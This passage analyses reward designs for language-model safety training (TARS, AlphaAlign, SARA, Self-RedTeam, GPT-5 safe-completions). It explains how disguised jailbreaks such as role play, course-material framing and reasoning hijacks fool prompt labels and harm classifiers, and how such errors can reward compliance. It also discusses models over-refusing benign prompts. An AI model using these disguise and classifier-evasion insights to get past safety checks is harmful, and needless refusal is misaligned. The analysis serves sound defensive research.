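The TARS team compared the split rewards with a version that also used GRM on harmful prompts. They started from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and measured safety on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful behaviours, under four kinds of attack. They measured helpfulness by how often the model answered the safe questions in XSTest. For the split version, they varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% to trace the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

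The two approaches produced curves that lay close together. Combining them, with GRM on harmful prompts and an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, gave what the team calls a "shifted but equivalent" curve. The team reports this comparison as a graph, without exact scores. Splitting the rewards mainly helped by widening the range of trade-offs, which let the team choose a safer but less helpful model. A curve that was better throughout would have been stronger support for split rewards.

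The result also indicates roughly how much wrong labels would harm TARS. If every harmful prompt were mislabelled as harmless, the gate would score them all with GRM, and models trained that way were still competitive, so GRM must have scored safe answers higher fairly often. But many of the training prompts were openly harmful, such as a request for a strategy to steal intellectual property, and GRM may do worse when the harm is harder to see.

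### Why a fixed label can survive a disguise

The argument for choosing rewards by label is that developers often know where a prompt came from. A known harmful request keeps its label when someone rewords it as a story or a classroom exercise, so the safety reward can train the policy to refuse disguised requests.

TARS includes prompts of this kind. Before reinforcement learning, the team ran an automated attack on their starting model and collected 800 successful or promising prompts across ten types of harm and twelve styles, including role play, slang and hypothetical scenarios. They labelled every prompt harmful because they had generated it as an attack. After training on equal shares of harmful and harmless prompts, the model resisted about 94% of attacks from PAIR, in which an attacker model repeatedly rewrites a request.

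Occasional labelling errors may not do much damage either. DeepSeek-R1 and TARS both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which calculates advantages within a group of responses to the same prompt, as MAGIC does. Take harmful prompts with one style of disguise, and suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of them have a harmless label. The policy answers each with a finished email a share $p$ of the time and refuses otherwise. Assume the helpfulness reward favours the email, the safety reward favours the refusal, and each reward gives all emails one score and all refusals another. The email's average advantage is then

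$$(2\varepsilon - 1)\sqrt{\frac{1 - p}{p}}$$

This is positive only if more than half of the labels are wrong. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the gap between the two scores, so each prompt effectively counts as a vote for complying or refusing.

The calculation assumes that the policy treats all prompts in that style alike. It suggests that scattered labelling errors matter less than consistent ones. If a disguise fools the labeller most of the time, training will reward compliance with prompts that use it, even if 99% of the labels in the whole dataset are correct.

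### Where labels go wrong

Some labeling errors are likely to be consistent. The TARS team took ordinary harmless prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and made sure that it contained no explicit harmful requests. A disguised request isn't explicit, so it could pass this check and keep its harmless label.

The ambiguous prompts carry a different risk. They come from OR-Bench, which used language models to write harmful prompts, turn them into harmless ones that still sound toxic, and filter the results. If a rewrite keeps the harmful aim and the filter misses it, the gate will treat a harmful request as harmless. One finished prompt asks for a tutorial on making a parody account of a public figure while keeping it clearly fictional, and its label depends heavily on that last condition.

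Mislabeling a harmless prompt as harmful does less damage in TARS. One of the generated attacks is a few lines of mock code that mention hacking a national security database but would do nothing. If that prompt is harmless, a safe and useful answer can still earn the full safety reward. The policy loses the incentive to be useful on that prompt, but the reward doesn't push it to refuse.

### AlphaAlign: the label decides whether to refuse

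Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, rely on the label even more heavily. Their reward is

$$R(x, y) = r_f V_f(y) + \begin{cases} r_a V_r(y) & \text{if } x \text{ is labelled harmful} \\ -r_a V_r(y) + R_h(x, y) & \text{if } x \text{ is labelled benign} \end{cases}$$

Here $V_f$ is 1 when the response has the right format, and $V_r$ is 1 when the answer contains a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot". The constants $r_f$ and $r_a$ set the size of each reward. The helpfulness bonus $R_h$ goes only to answers that don't refuse and score above the group's average, and it is never negative.

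If the attacker's course request were labelled benign, a refusal would lose $r_a$ under AlphaAlign, while a finished email would lose nothing and might earn a bonus. AlphaAlign's formula always scores refusing a prompt labelled benign lower than complying in the same format. In DeepSeek-R1 and TARS, a preference model that had learned something about harm could still rank the refusal higher.

With sound labels, though, the method works well. Zhang and colleagues drew 3,000 harmful prompts from an existing collection, half of them reworded by changing the language or context, and kept the harmful label on every one. They added 3,000 ordinary benign prompts and the labelled questions from XSTest. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the attack success rate fell from 67.7% to 4.6% under PAIR and from 31.6% to 6.4% on the jailbreaks in WildGuardTest. Accuracy on harmless questions that resemble harmful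 ones rose from 88.9% to 91.3%. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attack success rate under PAIR fell from 44.4% to 0.2%, but accuracy on the harmless questions also fell, from 96.3% to 93.1%.

These results make it hard to blame DeepSeek-R1's poor jailbreak performance on label-based rewards in general. AlphaAlign and TARS both trained on reworded attacks labeled harmful. Guo and colleagues describe their 12,000 safety prompts only as questions about harmlessness, so it isn't clear how many were disguised. The models and tests also differ too much for a direct comparison.

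### SARA: scoring the reasoning as well

SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), the September 2026 method in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, still chooses the reward by prompt label. For prompts labelled harmful, the reward is

$$R_{\text{harm}} = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{cot}} \cdot \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{ans}}$$

where $R_{\text{cot}}$ and $R_{\text{ans}}$ are safety scores for the reasoning and the answer, $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number of sentences before the first that recognises the harm and acts on it by refusing, stopping or redirecting. If no sentence does this, $k = N$ and the first term is zero. A perfectly safe answer then earns only 0.5. If the recognition comes after 5 of 20 sentences and the reasoning scores 0.8 for safety, the same answer earns 0.8.

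The SARA team tested this against RECAP, which rewards only the final answer, on an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one test, an attacker forced the model to begin its reasoning with text that leaned towards complying.

| Measure | RECAP, forced opening | SARA, forced opening | RECAP, ordinary prompts | SARA, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning recognises harm | 57.8% | 75.1% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
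| Reasoning and answer agree on safety | 70.9% | 85.3% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| Final answer is safe | 99.4% | 97.4% | 98.8% | 95.4% |

Scoring the reasoning helped most when the attack targeted the reasoning, but it made final answers slightly less safe in both settings, which matters if users see only the answer. Better reasoning scores did little to stop H-CoT, an attack that hijacks a model's safety reasoning and that neither method had trained on. Against it, SARA gave safe answers 52% of the time and RECAP 50%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, both methods scored 56%.

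On prompts labelled benign, SARA uses only a judge's score, from 1 for a fully helpful answer down to 0 for a full refusal. If a disguised attack is labelled benign, the policy gets no credit for detecting the harm and loses reward if it refuses as a result.

### Prompts that aren't in the dataset

A fixed dataset also becomes dated as the policy changes. The TARS team generated attacks against their starting model, so the prompts reflect that model's weaknesses. Training may fix those weaknesses but leave others that a new round of attacks would expose. Zhang and colleagues list adapting jailbreaks during training as future work.

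If an attacker model writes new prompts throughout training, those prompts have no dataset label, so the gate has to rely on seed prompts or a judge.

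## Self-RedTeam: a classifier labels the attacker's rewritten prompt

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues use a classifier to label each prompt that the attacker model writes. This label determines whether the defender is rewarded for refusing or for answering. A second label, for harm in the response, affects the reward regardless of the prompt label. If the classifier labels a disguised harmful prompt as benign, the defender loses its reward for refusing, but a harmful answer can still lower its reward.

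### One model in two roles

A single language model plays both attacker and defender. A round of training goes like this:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or benign seed prompt and rewrites it, keeping its aim.
2. The defender answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the seed.
3. A judge labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.
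4. The labels determine a reward for each role, and both rewards update the shared weights.

Liu and colleagues took 26,000 seed prompts from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful. Half of the seeds go to the defender without a rewrite, so it is also trained on plain requests. The attacker and defender both write private reasoning before their public text. The judge receives only the public text, so harmful content in the reasoning doesn't affect the reward.

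The judge, from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), is a classifier with 7 billion parameters that takes a prompt and a response and outputs all three labels. It can process the prompt and response together, as Llama 2's safety model does, so one disguise could cause errors in both harm labels.

### What the defender earns

The defender's reward has the same two main terms as MAGIC's: $\pm r_{harm}$ for the safety of the response and $\pm r_{ref}$ for whether refusing or answering suits the prompt's label. A third term rewards correct formatting.

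The prompt label therefore gates only the refusal term. DeepSeek-R1 drops its safety reward altogether when a prompt is in the helpfulness dataset, but here the harm term always applies. For a disguised attack, the payoffs are:

| Defender's response | Prompt labelled harmful (correct) | Prompt labelled benign (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | $r_{harm} + r_{ref}$ | $r_{harm} - r_{ref}$ |
| Safe answer that isn't a refusal | $r_{harm} - r_{ref}$ | $r_{harm} + r_{ref}$ |
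| Harmful answer, detected | $-r_{harm} - r_{ref}$ | $-r_{harm} + r_{ref}$ |
| Harmful answer, missed | $r_{harm} - r_{ref}$ | $r_{harm} + r_{ref}$ |

Suppose the attacker's course request fools the prompt label, and the judge detects a share $d$ of the finished phishing emails. Writing one earns the defender, on average,

$$r_{ref} + (1 - 2d)\,r_{harm}$$

while refusing earns $r_{harm} - r_{ref}$. The email does better whenever

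$$d < \frac{r_{ref}}{r_{harm}}$$

Liu and colleagues don't publish values for the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the email scores higher than a refusal unless the judge catches every such email. If the refusal reward is half the harm reward, the email scores higher unless the judge catches at least half of them.

Besides refusing or writing the email, the model can explain how staff can recognise phishing emails. This always earns $r_{harm} + r_{ref}$, the highest reward available. On average, it earns $2d\,r_{harm}$ more than the finished email, so it is the better choice if there is any chance of detection. With a harm reward of 1, a refusal reward of 0.5 and a detection rate of 40%, the explanation earns 1.5, the email 0.7 and the refusal 0.5.

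So when the classifier mislabels a harmful prompt as harmless, training pushes the defender away from refusing, but not necessarily towards harm. The effect depends largely on what the defender already tends to write. In some experiments, Liu and colleagues started from an "abliterated" Llama 3.1 8B, a version whose refusal behaviour had been removed. It complied with 99.1% of the disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak. Such a model would seldom write the safe explanation early in training, so the updates would rarely reinforce it.

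A disguise may also fool the label only some of the time. If it does so with probability $m$, independently of whether the judge detects the harmful answer, the email beats a refusal when

$$d < (2m - 1)\,\frac{r_{ref}}{r_{harm}}$$

As with dataset labels, this can happen only if $m$ is above one half. But Liu and colleagues normalise over the whole batch for each role rather than within groups, so the ratio between the two rewards still matters.

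### When the label is right

When the classifier labels the rewritten prompt correctly, a safe explanation can still earn less than a flat refusal, as in MAGIC. The gap here is $2r_{ref}$, and the explanation earns no more than a harmful email that the judge fails to flag.

WildGuard's definition of a refusal makes this less of a problem. Rao and colleagues count "redirecting refusals" and "selective refusals" as refusals, so a defender that declines to write the email and then explains the warning signs might still earn the full reward. The penalty would fall on answers that are just as safe but never decline anything. This creates an incentive for the defender to open with a refusal even when the rest of the answer is useful.

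The reward also doesn't measure how good an answer is, and Liu and colleagues found that training on the game alone hurt performance in ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell from 33.4% to 20.7%. When they added supervised training on 30,000 ordinary examples, with responses from the starting model, the win rate was 34.9%.

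### What the attacker earns for a good disguise

The attacker receives the negative of the defender's harm and refusal rewards. With only these rewards, it could ignore the seed and write whatever the defender handles badly. Liu and colleagues therefore include a revision term, which adds $r_{rev}$ to the attacker's reward when the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed and subtracts $r_{rev}$ when the labels differ. This term is meant to keep a balance of harmful and benign prompts in training.

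A mismatch can mean either that the rewrite lost its harmful aim or that it hid that aim so well that the judge missed it. The revision term penalises both cases equally.

When a rewrite of a harmful seed draws a harmful answer, the attacker's reward depends on what the judge detects. If the judge labels both the prompt and the answer harmful, the attacker receives $r_{harm} + r_{ref} + r_{rev}$. If it labels only the answer harmful, the attacker receives $r_{harm} - r_{ref} - r_{rev}$. If it labels neither harmful, the attacker receives $-r_{harm} - r_{ref} - r_{rev}$, the lowest possible total apart from formatting. This last attack would be the most useful one to find, because the defender is rewarded for complying with it.

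The training probably under-samples disguises that fool WildGuard. This is an inference from the rewards, and Liu and colleagues don't test it directly. They do instruct the attacker that a rewritten harmful prompt should "still be detected as harmful by the safety classifier", which supports the inference. One of the published rewrites also supports it. It turns a seed about exploiting vulnerable people into a request for a phishing scheme aimed at people who have lost their jobs, which is more specific than the seed but hardly disguised.

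The attacker still learns to disguise its requests. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 of its attacks by main strategy. Around 30% played down the request with softer wording, 28% wrapped it in a detailed context, 24% only implied the harm and 11% gave it a moral justification. Disguised attacks therefore remain in training, but the revision term favours those that WildGuard can still recognise as harmful.

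The incentive can also reverse when the defender refuses. If the classifier mislabels a harmful prompt as benign, the defender appears to have refused a benign request, and the attacker's reward changes by $2(r_{ref} - r_{rev})$. The attacker gains from this error if the refusal reward is larger than the revision reward. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, only about 50% of its rewrites kept the seed's label.

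That figure doesn't show the attacker was fooling WildGuard. Half the seeds were benign, so an attacker that turned every seed into an openly harmful request would also match the seeds' labels half the time. This attacker had become repetitive, putting 86% of its attacks into a detailed context and repeatedly returning to disinformation campaigns. A count of harmful seeds whose rewrites people still considered harmful but WildGuard labelled benign would show whether the attacker was fooling it.

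Sharing parameters between the attacker and defender also reduces the number of attacks. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker refused about 25% of requests to write a prompt, apparently because the defender's caution carried over into the attacker role. For the Qwen2.5 models, the refusal rate was 0.11% or lower.

### Why not use the seed's label?

If Liu and colleagues had rewarded the defender according to the seed's label, as Paulus and colleagues do, no disguise could have flipped the refusal term. But a judge that labels the rewritten prompt can correct the label when the rewrite drifts from its seed.

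Which error is worse depends on how often each happens. Drift seems common when an attacker is optimized for reward without constraints, and the revision term is meant to limit it. But the judge's errors are more likely to be consistent, since it will tend to mislabel prompts that use the same kind of disguise. Liu and colleagues don't report a run that differs only in using the seed's label for the defender's reward, so we can't tell from their results which choice is better.

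### A safety guarantee for a simpler game

Liu and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about a game without these extra terms. A reward model gives each prompt-response pair a score between −1 and 1. Unsafe responses score −1 and safe ones score at least 0. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. According to the theorem, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

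The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward to −1, so the defender can't average more than that. But a defender that refused everything would average at least 0. The defender could therefore improve by switching to refusals, so the players weren't at an equilibrium.

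"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, so a phishing email that the reward model fails to flag still satisfies the theorem. The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, but a language model samples its responses. If the safe responses to a prompt score well above 0, they could offset an occasional unsafe one, and the attacker might gain nothing by sending that prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training may not reach a perfect equilibrium in practice.

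Self-RedTeam trains on a modified version of the game in its proof. The proof assumes that refusal is always a better fallback than an unsafe response. With the added refusal term, refusing a mislabelled prompt earns $r_{harm} - r_{ref}$ and a detected harmful answer earns $-r_{harm} + r_{ref}$. Refusal is therefore the better fallback only if $r_{harm}$ is larger than $r_{ref}$. This weakness is limited, because a safe answer that isn't a refusal still earns more than either.

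The revision term does more damage to the guarantee. Only the attacker receives it, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and the attacker may leave a weakness alone. Suppose the defender refuses every prompt that the judge recognises as harmful but writes a detectable harmful answer to one disguise that fools the prompt label. Switching to that disguise changes the attacker's reward by

$$(r_{harm} - r_{ref} - r_{rev}) - (-r_{harm} - r_{ref} + r_{rev}) = 2(r_{harm} - r_{rev})$$

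If the revision reward is at least as large as the harm reward, the attacker gains nothing by switching, and the unsafe response can survive at equilibrium. The theorem still explains why one would train an attacker and a defender together, but it doesn't cover the disguises for which a guarantee would be most valuable.

### How well the defender resists disguised attacks

The main test uses disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, some harmful and some benign. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with defender-only training on a fixed set of prompts. They ran each method with and without the supervised examples, and also tried self-play without private reasoning.

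| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: benign compliance | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: benign compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 99.2% | 67.5% | 98.4% |
| Defender-only | 59.4% | 98.5% | 34.5% | 95.2% |
| Defender-only, supervised examples | 56.6% | 99.2% | 25.9% | 94.1% |
| Self-play | 31.8% | 94.0% | 14.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-play, supervised examples | 48.9% | 97.9% | 21.4% | 93.6% |
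| Self-play, no private reasoning | 37.3% | 95.2% | 2.4% | 52.8% |

The full method, self-play with supervised examples, considerably reduced attack success on both models, and the defender still answered most benign prompts that resembled attacks. But nearly half of the disguised attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded after training. On the WildGuardTest prompts, 0.2% of plain harmful requests and 17.9% of disguised ones succeeded against the same model.

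Defender-only training, which uses no live attacker, produced much of the improvement. For Llama 3.1 8B with supervised examples, it reduced attack success to 25.9%, and self-play lowered it by another 4.5 points. The gap was wider for the abliterated Llama, where attack success was 43.2% with defender-only training and 24.0% with self-play, but benign compliance fell from 89.4% to 80.6%. Liu and colleagues report the 24.0% as an average over eight checkpoints, with a spread of about 8 points, so a 4.5-point difference on a similar model isn't strong evidence.

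After self-play without private reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B refused almost half of the benign prompts that were worded like attacks, yet it answered 98.5% of XSTest's safe questions, which have no disguise. The defender seems to have learned to refuse prompts worded like jailbreaks. Benign rewrites should discourage this, provided the judge, WildGuard, labels them benign. If it labeled some of them harmful, the refusal term would have rewarded the defender for refusing them.

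Liu and colleagues also tested attacks that spread a harmful aim over three turns of fairly innocent-looking questions. Training had included only single prompts. Attack success fell from 76% to 42% for Llama 3.1 8B but only from 88% to 80% for Qwen2.5-7B. The test covered 50 harmful behaviours, so the drop for Qwen2.5-7B amounts to four behaviours.

All these figures come from finished models answering without a judge. They show that training with Self-RedTeam's rewards can improve resistance to disguises, but the remaining failures could come from mislabelled prompts, missed harmful answers or disguises that the attacker never wrote. The main test is also fairly close to the training data. Its prompts come from the same dataset as the seeds, and Rao and colleagues used the same rewriting method to make WildGuard's training prompts.

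### Is the prompt or the response easier to label?

The payoffs depend on the error rates of two labels, one on the disguised prompt and one on the response. Rao and colleagues evaluated both kinds of label on WildGuardTest, a set of 1,725 prompt-response pairs, each annotated by three people. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. Some of the disguised prompts are benign.

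| Judge | Plain prompts | Disguised prompts | Responses to plain prompts | Responses to disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 | 81.5 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4 | 93.4 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6 | 46.1 | 78.2 | 47.9 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive) | 82.0 | 74.5 | 57.6 | 40.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 16.3 | 6.8 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

When the prompt is disguised, WildGuard's score drops by 13 points on responses and only 6 on prompts, leaving it much less accurate on responses than on prompts. Disguises make Llama Guard 2's prompt labels unreliable, and its response labels end up about as poor.

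Part of the gap may come from F1 itself, which falls when harmful items are rarer. A judge that catches 85% of harmful items and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones gets an F1 of 87 if half the items are harmful, but 76 if a fifth are. Harmful responses are probably rarer than harmful prompts in this test, because Rao and colleagues paired prompts with refusals as well as compliant answers.

The rarity of harmful items can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't by itself lower simple agreement, which was also lower for responses. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with people's on 500 training items and found that they matched on 92% of prompts and 82% of responses. People also find both tasks hard. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between annotators was 0.55 for harm in prompts and 0.50 for harm in responses, compared with 0.72 for whether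 a response was a refusal.

WildGuard labels disguised prompts more accurately than the responses to them, but its prompt labels seem to depend more on having seen similar disguises in training. Without the artificial disguised prompts and their responses in its training data, its F1 on disguised prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1, while its F1 on the responses only fell from 68.4 to 67.8. Self-RedTeam's attacker keeps changing its prompts, and their perplexity under the starting model (a measure of how unexpected a text is) rose from 8.6 to 24.7. WildGuard's F1 on these prompts may therefore be lower than 85.5.

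The Moderation API's low scores are also relevant to TARS, which uses the API as a safety reward. However, its accuracy could differ in TARS, because Rao and colleagues tested it in 2024 and used yes-or-no labels, while TARS uses the underlying ratings.

In deployment, a developer can combine both labels and block an exchange if either one indicates harm. Rao and colleagues used WildGuard this way to filter Tulu 2, an open chat model, and attack success on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. With MD-Judge, a filter that scores only the response, it fell to 25.7%. MD-Judge is about as accurate as WildGuard on responses to disguised prompts, so the prompt label probably made most of the difference. Self-RedTeam's rewards don't combine the labels this way. A wrong prompt label reverses the refusal term even when the response label is correct.

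Newer classifiers have improved more on responses than on prompts. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores on WildGuardTest for plain and disguised prompts combined. The 8-billion-parameter version ties with WildGuard on prompts, at 88.9, and the 4-billion-parameter version scores 79.5 on responses against WildGuard's 75.4. Liu and colleagues also trained with Qwen3Guard in place of WildGuard. Qwen3Guard's developers use it as a training reward too. Changing the classifier helps test whether the method depends on one classifier's blind spots, but these scores give little reason to expect Qwen3Guard to label prompts better.

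Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on context, and it would fit many dual-use requests. Self-RedTeam's refusal term requires a binary label, so someone has to decide in advance whether controversial prompts count as harmful. For the course request, that decision determines whether the defender gets a higher reward for refusing or for explaining.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best classifiers have similar average scores for classifying prompts across five tests. PolyGuard leads at 89.4, WildGuard scores 88.0, and the paper's own model scores 87.7 with only 0.3 billion parameters. That model can also detect eleven jailbreak strategies, and the paper tests a rule that labels a prompt unsafe whenever it uses one. The main results leave this rule out because another combination scored better on average.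 In Self-RedTeam, the rule would label many rewritten benign seeds harmful and reward the defender for refusing them.

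## GPT-5 safe-completions: scoring the answer instead of the intent

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models mainly to comply or refuse based on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates the problem with two prompts given to o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. Both ask for the same electrical details for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full, with calculations and a parts list. The other bluntly asks how to light the charge, and o3 refused it in one sentence.

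In the published excerpts of its reasoning, o3 treated the engineering version as a technical calculation. It classed the blunt version as a request for instructions for an explosive or incendiary device and concluded that it had to refuse. The team calls the blunt version slightly more explicitly malicious, but it doesn't state a harmful purpose either. The main difference is tone, so a user who was refused could have reworded the question and tried again.

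GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the engineering version. It referred the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed professionals, and offered to write a checklist or a circuit template without numbers. That is safer if the sender is building a bomb, but a fireworks technician gets less help from GPT-5 than from o3. The team picked this example, and it shows only how the finished models behave, not what rewards either model received for similar prompts in training.

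### Two training stages

The method builds on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to teach o1 and o3 to reason about written content rules before answering. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, works much like Llama 2-Chat's context distillation, but the text added to the prompt consists of the relevant content rules and an instruction to consult them. The policy trains on the written reasoning as well as the answer, and a judge given the rules discards examples with unsafe answers.

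Deliberative alignment instructed the model to either comply or refuse. Safe-completion training lets it answer a harmless request directly, give high-level guidance without operational detail, or refuse with a short reason and constructive alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Previously, the reward depended on whether the model had refused when it should. The new reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

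$$r(x, y) = h(x, y) \cdot s(x, y)$$

where $h$ is a helpfulness score and $s$ a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A response that fully follows the content rules gets a safety score of 1, and a severe or definite violation gets 0. Borderline and minor violations fall in between. Both reward models take the prompt and the final answer as input, so they don't score the reasoning.

The helpfulness model gives each answer a single score, which is high if the answer helps either directly or indirectly. An answer helps directly by doing what the user asked, and indirectly by serving the user's wider goals and well-being, for instance with a well-explained refusal and a relevant alternative.

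This makes the product a response-level gate, because the safety score determines how much helpfulness counts. For a fully safe answer, an extra 0.1 of helpfulness adds 0.1 to the reward. At a safety score of 0.5 it adds 0.05, and at 0 it adds nothing.

### What still depends on the prompt

This method still relies on prompt labels. The team applies this reward to safety-related prompts and assumes that each one has a category, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy. The category determines which content rules the safety model uses. The team doesn't explain how it identifies safety-related prompts or what reward other prompts receive. If a disguised attack weren't identified as safety-related, this reward might never apply to it. If it were given the wrong category, the safety model could use the wrong rules.

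For the new method, OpenAI rewrote its rules on illicit behaviour, replacing a test of whether the prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing with a test of whether the response would provide "meaningful facilitation". This means making a harmful act materially easier. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, ideas for a crime and disclosures of sensitive data can all count. If a user asks how car thieves operate, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods, but not a detailed guide.

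Stated intent is an exception. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse courteously, even if the information they want would otherwise be allowed. The same general information can therefore be safe after one prompt and unsafe after another.

A disguise can still help an attacker under these rules. Someone who openly asks for an email to steal a company's passwords should get a refusal. If they ask for the email as course material, they may get a general explanation of how such emails work. The finished email should score badly under either wording, provided the safety model recognises it as usable.

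### Four answers to the course request

The scores below are invented to show how the product ranks different answers to the course request. The last column applies a strict threshold, which gives an answer its full helpfulness score if its safety score is at least 0.9 and zero otherwise.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Product | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished phishing email | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
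| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Advice on spotting such emails | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Similar advice with some reusable lines | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0 |

The product rewards the first three answers appropriately. The finished email earns nothing, no matter how innocent the prompt looked. The safe advice earns five times as much as the bare refusal, so refusing everything is a poor strategy. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, the safe advice could earn less than a bare refusal when the classifier correctly labelled the request harmful.

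The fourth answer breaks the content rules, though not badly, and still earns more than the fully safe advice, because 0.8 × 0.7 is more than 0.5 × 1. The stated aim is to maximise helpfulness while "strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores lets the policy trade some safety for enough extra helpfulness.

How tempting the trade is depends on the safe alternative. If the best fully safe answer has helpfulness $h$ and a slightly unsafe one has helpfulness $h'$ and safety $s'$, the unsafe one wins whenever

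$$s' > \frac{h}{h'}$$

With the scores in the table, the unsafe answer earns more reward than the best safe answer if its safety score is above 0.625. That threshold would fall to 0.25 if the best safe answer scored only 0.2 for helpfulness, and rise to 0.875 if it scored 0.7. Indirect helpfulness therefore makes refusals more pleasant and also reduces the advantage of leaking a little harmful detail, because it raises the score of the safe alternative.

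A strict threshold avoids the trade, but it gives the same zero to a dangerous answer and a nearly safe one, so a policy that writes only unsafe answers to some prompt gets no reward for making them less dangerous. It also brings back the jump in reward that Llama 2's gate has at its cutoff. A threshold helps only if it is strict enough, and Llama 2's threshold of 0.15 would have given the fourth answer its full helpfulness score of 0.8. Keeping the product but squaring the safety score would reduce that answer's reward to 0.39. The team doesn't report trying any of these alternatives.

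All of this assumes accurate safety scores. Suppose instead that the safety model catches a share $d$ of the finished emails, scoring those 0 and the rest 1. The average reward for such an email is then $0.95(1 - d)$. The safety model would have to catch more than 89% of these emails to make their average reward lower than that of a bare refusal, but 47% would be enough to make it lower than that of the safe advice. With a good safe alternative, the reward can therefore favor safe answers on average even if the safety model misses more harm. As with Llama 2's threshold, the policy could still learn to write the kind of email that the safety model misses. The reward is also computed for one answer at a time, so it can't account for harm that a user assembles from several answers.

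### The controlled comparison

To test the method, the team trained two versions of a model with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. One version had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. This is a much cleaner comparison than any available for Llama 2's gate. But the versions differ in both their supervised examples and their reward, so the comparison can't show how much the product contributed.

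The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model checked each answer against the relevant content rules and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also classified the user's intent as benign, dual-use or malicious, based only on the prompt.

| Intent | Safety after safe-completion training | Helpfulness of safe answers |
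|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher |

The large gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the rating scale. A bare refusal gets 1 and a response with safety advice gets 2, so adding advice to every refusal would raise the average by one point. The gain was larger, so some answers must have scored 3 or 4 by addressing part of the request or offering a concrete alternative. Those higher scores aren't necessarily alarming, because the team says its classifier tends to label some dual-use prompts malicious.

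The one setback was on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, where the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model. The team mentions this in a footnote and argues that the additional failures were probably minor. The policy may have learned to trade a little safety for usefulness, but the pattern might also come from the new supervised examples, which teach the model to give partial answers.

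The team has some evidence that the failures were milder. A reasoning model without access to the content rules rated the harm in each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high. With safe-completion training, the ratings shifted from moderate and high towards low and negligible for all three kinds of intent. Training could produce this shift by adding many trivial failures without removing any serious ones, so the team also compared severity across all answers, including safe ones, and found the same shift.

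On a separate set of 620 biology prompts, the two versions were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model's safe answers were about half a point more helpful. Some of the prompts looked dangerous but were harmless, so the set also tested for over-refusal.

Human reviewers largely agreed with the automated ratings. The team had three to five reviewers compare the two models' answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them the content rules. Reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal model. The share they rated clearly unsafe, the worst of four ratings, was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%; the rest were ties. They also tended to say the safe-completion model's answer better balanced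 helpfulness and safety.

These ratings matter because the reviewers used their own judgement of harm instead of the rules behind the training reward. But the team recruited people with a good record on knowledge-worker tasks, who may lack the expertise to notice when a technical answer contains the one detail an attacker needs.

### o3 against GPT-5

The team ran the same tests on o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5. The differences were generally larger, but they can't all be attributed to safe-completion training because these models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

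GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. The share of clearly unsafe answers fell by half.

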